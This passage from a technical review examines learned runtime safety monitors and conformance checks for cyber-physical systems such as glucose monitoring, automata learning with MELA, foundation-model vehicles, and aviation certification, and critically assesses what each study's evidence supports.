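| Source of the thresholds | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with faults | 1% | 2% | 0.96 |
| Runs without faults | 1% | 27% | 0.83 |
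| The same patient | 1% | 0% | 0.96 |
| Other patients | 8% | 8% | 0.89 |

The rules were the same in all four rows. A monitor that had learned only from normal operation missed more than a quarter of the hazards, but its false-alarm rate was as low as before, so a developer who checked it only on normal runs would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

Zhou and colleagues also used 30,240 days of records from a six-month clinical trial with 168 patients aged 14 to 71. The monitor with learned thresholds reached an F1 score of 0.86, and neural networks trained with the same rules reached 0.85. An F1 score of 0.86 means at least three quarters of the alarms were justified. The monitors predicted 99.5% of the serious events, defined as periods of at least 15 minutes with very low glucose or two hours with very high glucose.

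These data come from real patients, but they do not show that a monitor learned in a simulator works on a person, because each patient's thresholds came from 80% of that patient's own records and the test used the rest. Nor does the difference between 0.86 and the simulated scores measure the effect of moving from simulation to real patients. In the simulations, the same kind of monitor scored between 0.86 and 0.97, depending on the simulator and on whether Zhou and colleagues counted single readings or whole runs, and they do not state which count they used for the trial. The monitors also judged old records, so nobody knows how patients would have responded to the alarms.

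The results suggest that monitors can avoid the gap between simulation and reality by learning from real data, if the system often records unsafe events in ordinary use. A glucose sensor records low and high values every week, so a monitor can learn from the patient's own data. Collisions are too rare in ordinary driving for a car's monitor to learn about them this way.

### What conformance means in 2026

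*Synthesizing Behavioural Models of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Automata Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) presents MELA, a method that learns an automaton describing the system itself. Engineers can then check the automaton against their requirements. The two test systems are a simulated autopilot and an intrusion detector for internet routers, which moves between five states from "safe" to "alert".

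MELA first turns numbers into categories, such as fewer than 454 network connections, 454 to 3,499, and 3,500 or more. It uses decision trees to set the boundaries so that the categories match the system's states. It then arranges the recorded traces in a tree and merges states that appear equivalent. To check conformance, MELA records new traces and counts how many the automaton accepts. The automaton accepts a trace if it goes through the same states when given the same inputs. If the share of accepted traces is too low, MELA collects more data and learns again.

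The fresh traces show only things the system really did, but they can still expose errors in MELA's automata because those automata are deterministic. After a given sequence of inputs, each automaton can be in only one state. If that state is wrong for inputs that occur in the test, the check finds the error. A nondeterministic automaton that allowed any state after any input would accept every trace and pass.

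An automaton can still permit too much on inputs that never occur in the test, because merging states adds behaviour that nobody recorded. For example, if the detector always leaves the "safe" state before traffic becomes heavy, a merged automaton might still contain a transition for heavy traffic in that state. This transition would not affect the share of accepted traces, whether it is right or wrong.

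If the merged automaton violates a requirement but the recorded traces do not, MELA, by Ayoughi and colleagues, attributes the violation to merging and reports the requirement as satisfied. This removes false alarms, but it also discards correct predictions of failures that have not yet occurred in the data. Ayoughi and colleagues state that the verdict is guaranteed only for the recorded behaviour. For a safety monitor, it would be more cautious to run the inputs that lead to the violation on the system, as black-box checking does.

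Seven of the nine automata for the intrusion detector scored 100% on 500 fresh traces. The longest group of fresh traces averaged 345 steps. That is about a quarter of the length of the traces used for learning, which are listed as 1,402 to 1,530 steps, though Ayoughi and colleagues describe it as half. The autopilot tests had only six traces each for climbing and descending. Even if an automaton accepts all six, it could be wrong on up to 39% of such traces, at 95% confidence. The published score for descending, 86.96%, cannot be a share of six traces, so it must measure something else, perhaps the share of matching steps.

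The checks that go by the name of conformance therefore support quite different claims:

| Check | What it compares | What it can overlook |
|---|---|---|
| W-method | Outputs of a device and its design | Faults that need more extra states than the tester allowed for |
| Track tests by Fremont and colleagues | Positions in real and simulated runs | Larger deviations in runs that nobody measured |
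| Refinement of interval HMMs | Lowest and highest risk in the learned model | Narrow intervals around wrong probabilities |
| MELA | States in fresh traces and in the automaton | Errors on inputs that are missing from the test |

Of the four, only the track tests compare a model with a physical vehicle.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026) is a research agenda for vehicles and robots that contain foundation models, such as large language models and models that interpret images. It proposes software that translates what these models perceive into a symbolic world model, an explicit description of objects and their relations, such as "a pedestrian is on the crossing ahead". Conformance testing, in yet another use of the term, would then check whether the sequence of descriptions and actions follows traffic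 rules and safety requirements. The failures would help to correct the specifications and to set the thresholds at which a runtime monitor switches to a safe controller.

The complete arrangement, in which test failures improve specifications and set a monitor's thresholds, is a proposal, though parts of it already exist. Zheng and colleagues cite TARGET, which turns written traffic rules into simulated driving tests, and SAFE, which reconstructs crashes from accident reports. Both generate tests for driving systems, but neither learns monitors. Zheng and colleagues also say that thresholds set by testing are not formal guarantees.

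The proposal also moves the gap, which now lies between the world and its symbolic description. If the perception software overlooks a pedestrian, the description contains no pedestrian, and the car's behaviour conforms to every rule about pedestrians. Something similar happened in the collision at GoMentum, where Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. A separate measurement of the dummy's position reveals the error on a test track, but the monitor has no such measurement on a public road. Zheng and colleagues recognise that perception errors carry over into the description, and they want each component to report the uncertainty of its output.

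### From experiments to service

Torfah, Cluitmans, Nesterini, van der Maas, Skurka and their colleagues ran their learned monitors in simulators or on mathematical models. None of those studies reports a monitor in regular service on a vehicle or aircraft.

Related work has also mostly stayed in simulation. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) trained a monitor for software agents that learn by trial and error, and tested it on three standard benchmark problems. It predicted violations about halfway through a run. They point out that such agents often learn in a simulator and then work in surroundings that change. These changes may also affect the monitor, because it uses the agent's estimates of future reward. If the agent formed these estimates in the simulator, they may look normal after conditions have changed.

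In aviation, a system must be certified before it enters service. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a NASA monitor for an aircraft that follows the runway's centreline by camera. They developed the monitor with the flight simulator X-Plane, and it can switch between two neural networks or to a conventional fallback. They list the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's objectives for applicants, which include providing "quantifiable generalization guarantees" for learned components and recording the operating conditions that determined their choice of training and test data. An error bound from a random test could help to meet the first objective, and the record would show the conditions for which the bound holds.

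He and Schumann also follow an industry standard for switching away from untrusted components, in which the monitor is conventional software with its own certification. A small learned automaton is closer to such software than a neural network is, but engineers would still have to justify the simulator or model that supplied the correct verdicts.
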